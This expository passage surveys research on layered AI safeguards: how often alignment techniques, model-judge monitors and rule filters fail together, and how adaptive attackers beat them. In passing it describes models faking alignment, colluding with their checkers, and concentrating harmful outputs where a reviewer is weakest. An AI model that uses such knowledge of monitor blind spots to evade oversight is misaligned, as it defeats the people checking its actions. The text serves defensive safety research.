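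Combining several weaker techniques can leave less risk than using one stronger technique if their failures are independent. A single technique with a 1% chance of failing leaves a 1% risk. Ten independent techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing leave a risk of 1 in 10 billion. But if the ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is higher than with the single technique. Even if they usually fail independently, a common cause that has a 1% chance of occurring and defeats all ten would keep the total risk at 1% or more.

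These probabilities differ from a pfd because a condition such as a model that only pretends to be aligned would affect the whole system rather than a fraction of requests. Counting failures on random requests would therefore not measure the probability of that condition.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
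- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering adjusts the internal signals that a model associates with concepts such as honesty.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a task among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the combined result.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

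They then asked which of seven conditions might defeat each technique:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; unclear for debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
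| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

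Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to adopt, and they share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap largely to the standard training process all three rely on. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only the last condition. As far as they knew, nobody had built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

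Dung and Mai based the comparison on judgement and call it exploratory. They assign no probabilities to the conditions, so sharing five unlikely conditions counts for more than sharing one likely condition. If good behaviour in training often fails to carry over, even their preferred combination would add little. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they expect to differ in important ways from the techniques they compared. Measurements exist for models that review other models' work.

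### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

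Shared errors matter when a reviewer works out its own answer and objects if that answer differs from the primary model's. Such a reviewer can catch a mistake even when its own answer is also wrong, as long as the two wrong answers differ. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly because some of their wrong answers matched its own.

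Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the measure

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models give the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that chance would be for independent models of the same accuracy. On questions with two options, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. If a real pair agreed on 91%, κ would be 0.5.

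One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. In a separate test, nine models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the judged models' accuracy. Both results are correlations, and the study measured similarity using multiple-choice questions.

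Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three were right about 92% of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual error rate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models that were right 66% of the time. Using different providers made no difference. Among six leading models, the average correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.28 after adjusting for which pairs the other leading models found hard, so shared difficulty explains only part of the dependence.

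The errors of leading and small models were only weakly correlated, at 0.07. The published averages imply that a small reviewer would miss about 43% of a leading model's errors, compared with 54% for a second leading model. But the small model would also raise many more false alarms, objecting to about a third of the leading model's correct choices, compared with 6% for the second leading model.

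Results from other tasks vary. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models made similar errors on the same estimation questions, with correlations of about 0.65 after reducing the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors.

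Most of the evidence suggests that more capable models err more alike, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its two best models, from the Claude and Gemini families, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models averaged 0.90 with each other. With 62 tasks, however, 0.12 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.4. How alike the models' errors are depends on the task and has to be measured for each use.

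### More than two layers

With three or more layers, knowing the exact correlation between every pair is not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three layers each fail on half of all demands, and every pair is independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If all three are fully independent, they fail together on one demand in eight. If the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both succeed, all three fail together on one demand in four. If the third fails exactly when only one of the first two fails, all three never fail together.

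Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The best single model got 16.4% of the problems wrong, and on nearly a third of those, none of the other 66 models had the right answer either.

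Joint failure also depended on the question format. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model failed on 10 of them. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it is in open-ended use.

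### Rules and model judges on the same actions

Tests of general knowledge are only indirect evidence about safeguards. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the layers themselves, using 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as commands to run on a computer. A safeguard should have blocked 560 of them. One layer consisted of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The results for two of the pairs were:

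| Pair of layers | Each misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Fixed rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The second judge caught only about half of what the first judge missed. The rules were less accurate than either judge, yet they caught 88% of one judge's misses. The failures of judges from different companies were about as dependent as those of judges from the same company.

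This supports choosing a backup that works differently. It also fits the case for simple, strongly assured guards, which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) also makes for general-purpose models. But a simple list of patterns is not necessarily a strong guard. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection from areas they were not written for. On another team's collection of risky code, every layer missed most cases, and the rules were only about halfway between complete dependence on the judges and independence. Yang also cautions that the main test, which detected no dependence between rules and judges, was too small to establish independence.

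Improving one layer did not necessarily improve the whole system. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Referrals to a person and changes in model version could both distort a claim about such a system. One judge often referred actions to a person instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not, so the claim has to state whether somebody will act on referrals in time. In 50 of the 112 batches of answers collected from another judge, the supplier used a different model version from the one requested, usually without notice. Developers who rely on an outside model may therefore not know when to repeat their tests.

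### When an opponent chooses the demands

All these rates are averages over a fixed collection of inputs. They are informative if demands do not depend on the safeguards, as with fog for the vehicle. But a person who wants a harmful answer can look for inputs that every layer misses, which shifts the demand profile to those inputs.

If the layers always treat the same input in the same way, an opponent who finds a request that defeats them all can repeat it and succeed every time until somebody closes the gap. This is true even if the layers fail together on only one ordinary request in a billion. The bound based on the better channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd) no longer helps, because that pfd is also an average over ordinary demands. A possibly perfect backup still helps, but less. If the opponent can always defeat the primary, the bound rises to the backup's probability of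 imperfection alone.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks. A system's owner does not know when the next new attack will come or whether it will succeed, and probabilities can express the owner's degree of belief about both. They agree that attacks differ from accidents in one important way, because intruders who find a weakness may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it. One measure they suggest is the average time until the first successful intrusion, which does not assume a fixed mix of inputs.

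Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three questions that are easy to confuse: whether an attacker who adapts to each layer separately can obtain the same harmful results despite each one, whether two layers fail on the same input, and what an attacker can achieve against all the layers working together. The answers to the first two questions do not determine the answer to the third.

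In an experiment with seven safeguards around a small open model, estimates based on each safeguard's separate results understated how often simulated opponents beat the complete system, in every case with enough data to tell. Each safeguard's results also depended on the opponent. One safeguard cut an opponent's success rate from 74% to 3%, but another opponent, using a thirtieth of the effort, succeeded against it 19% of the time.

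The guarded model could also change the mix of demands on its safeguards. Dung and Mai consider models that pretend to be aligned, and models that collude with those meant to check them. Suppose a reviewer misses 2% of most kinds of harmful output but 50% of one rare kind. It may catch nearly 98% of harmful outputs in a test, yet only half of those from a model that has learned to produce the rare kind. The bin-filling bound already assumes this kind of concentration, so it could be realistic here. But the bound still requires the primary's true pfd, and a model that behaves better in tests than in use would make the estimated pfd too low.

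### What layers still add

A layer can be useful against an attacker even if it is not independent of the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces successful attacks whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. Finding one input that gets past several layers can also take much longer than finding one that gets past a single layer. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others.

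More layers also give the operator more chances to notice an attack. Suppose each attempt has a probability *s* of succeeding and a separate probability *r* of leading the operator to stop the opponent. If neither changes from one attempt to the next, the opponent's chance of succeeding before being stopped is

$$\frac{s}{s+r}$$

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding (*s*) and a 1 in 100 chance of being detected (*r*), an opponent who keeps trying until detected has about a 9% chance of succeeding. A new layer that halves *s* or doubles *r* reduces this to about 5%. Without detection, a persistent opponent would eventually succeed even if *s* were halved, but would need an average of 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000.

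This benefit exists only if someone responds to alarms and opponents can neither learn much from failed attempts nor practise out of the operator's sight. Adding a layer that reacts to the same inputs as an existing one will not change either probability much.

Each layer can also block harmless requests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the complete system refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the layers' separate results. Developers therefore need to test the complete system with ordinary users' requests as well as with skilled attackers. They should also report how much effort each successful attack took and how many attempts the operator detected, since a low success rate means little if the attackers hardly tried.
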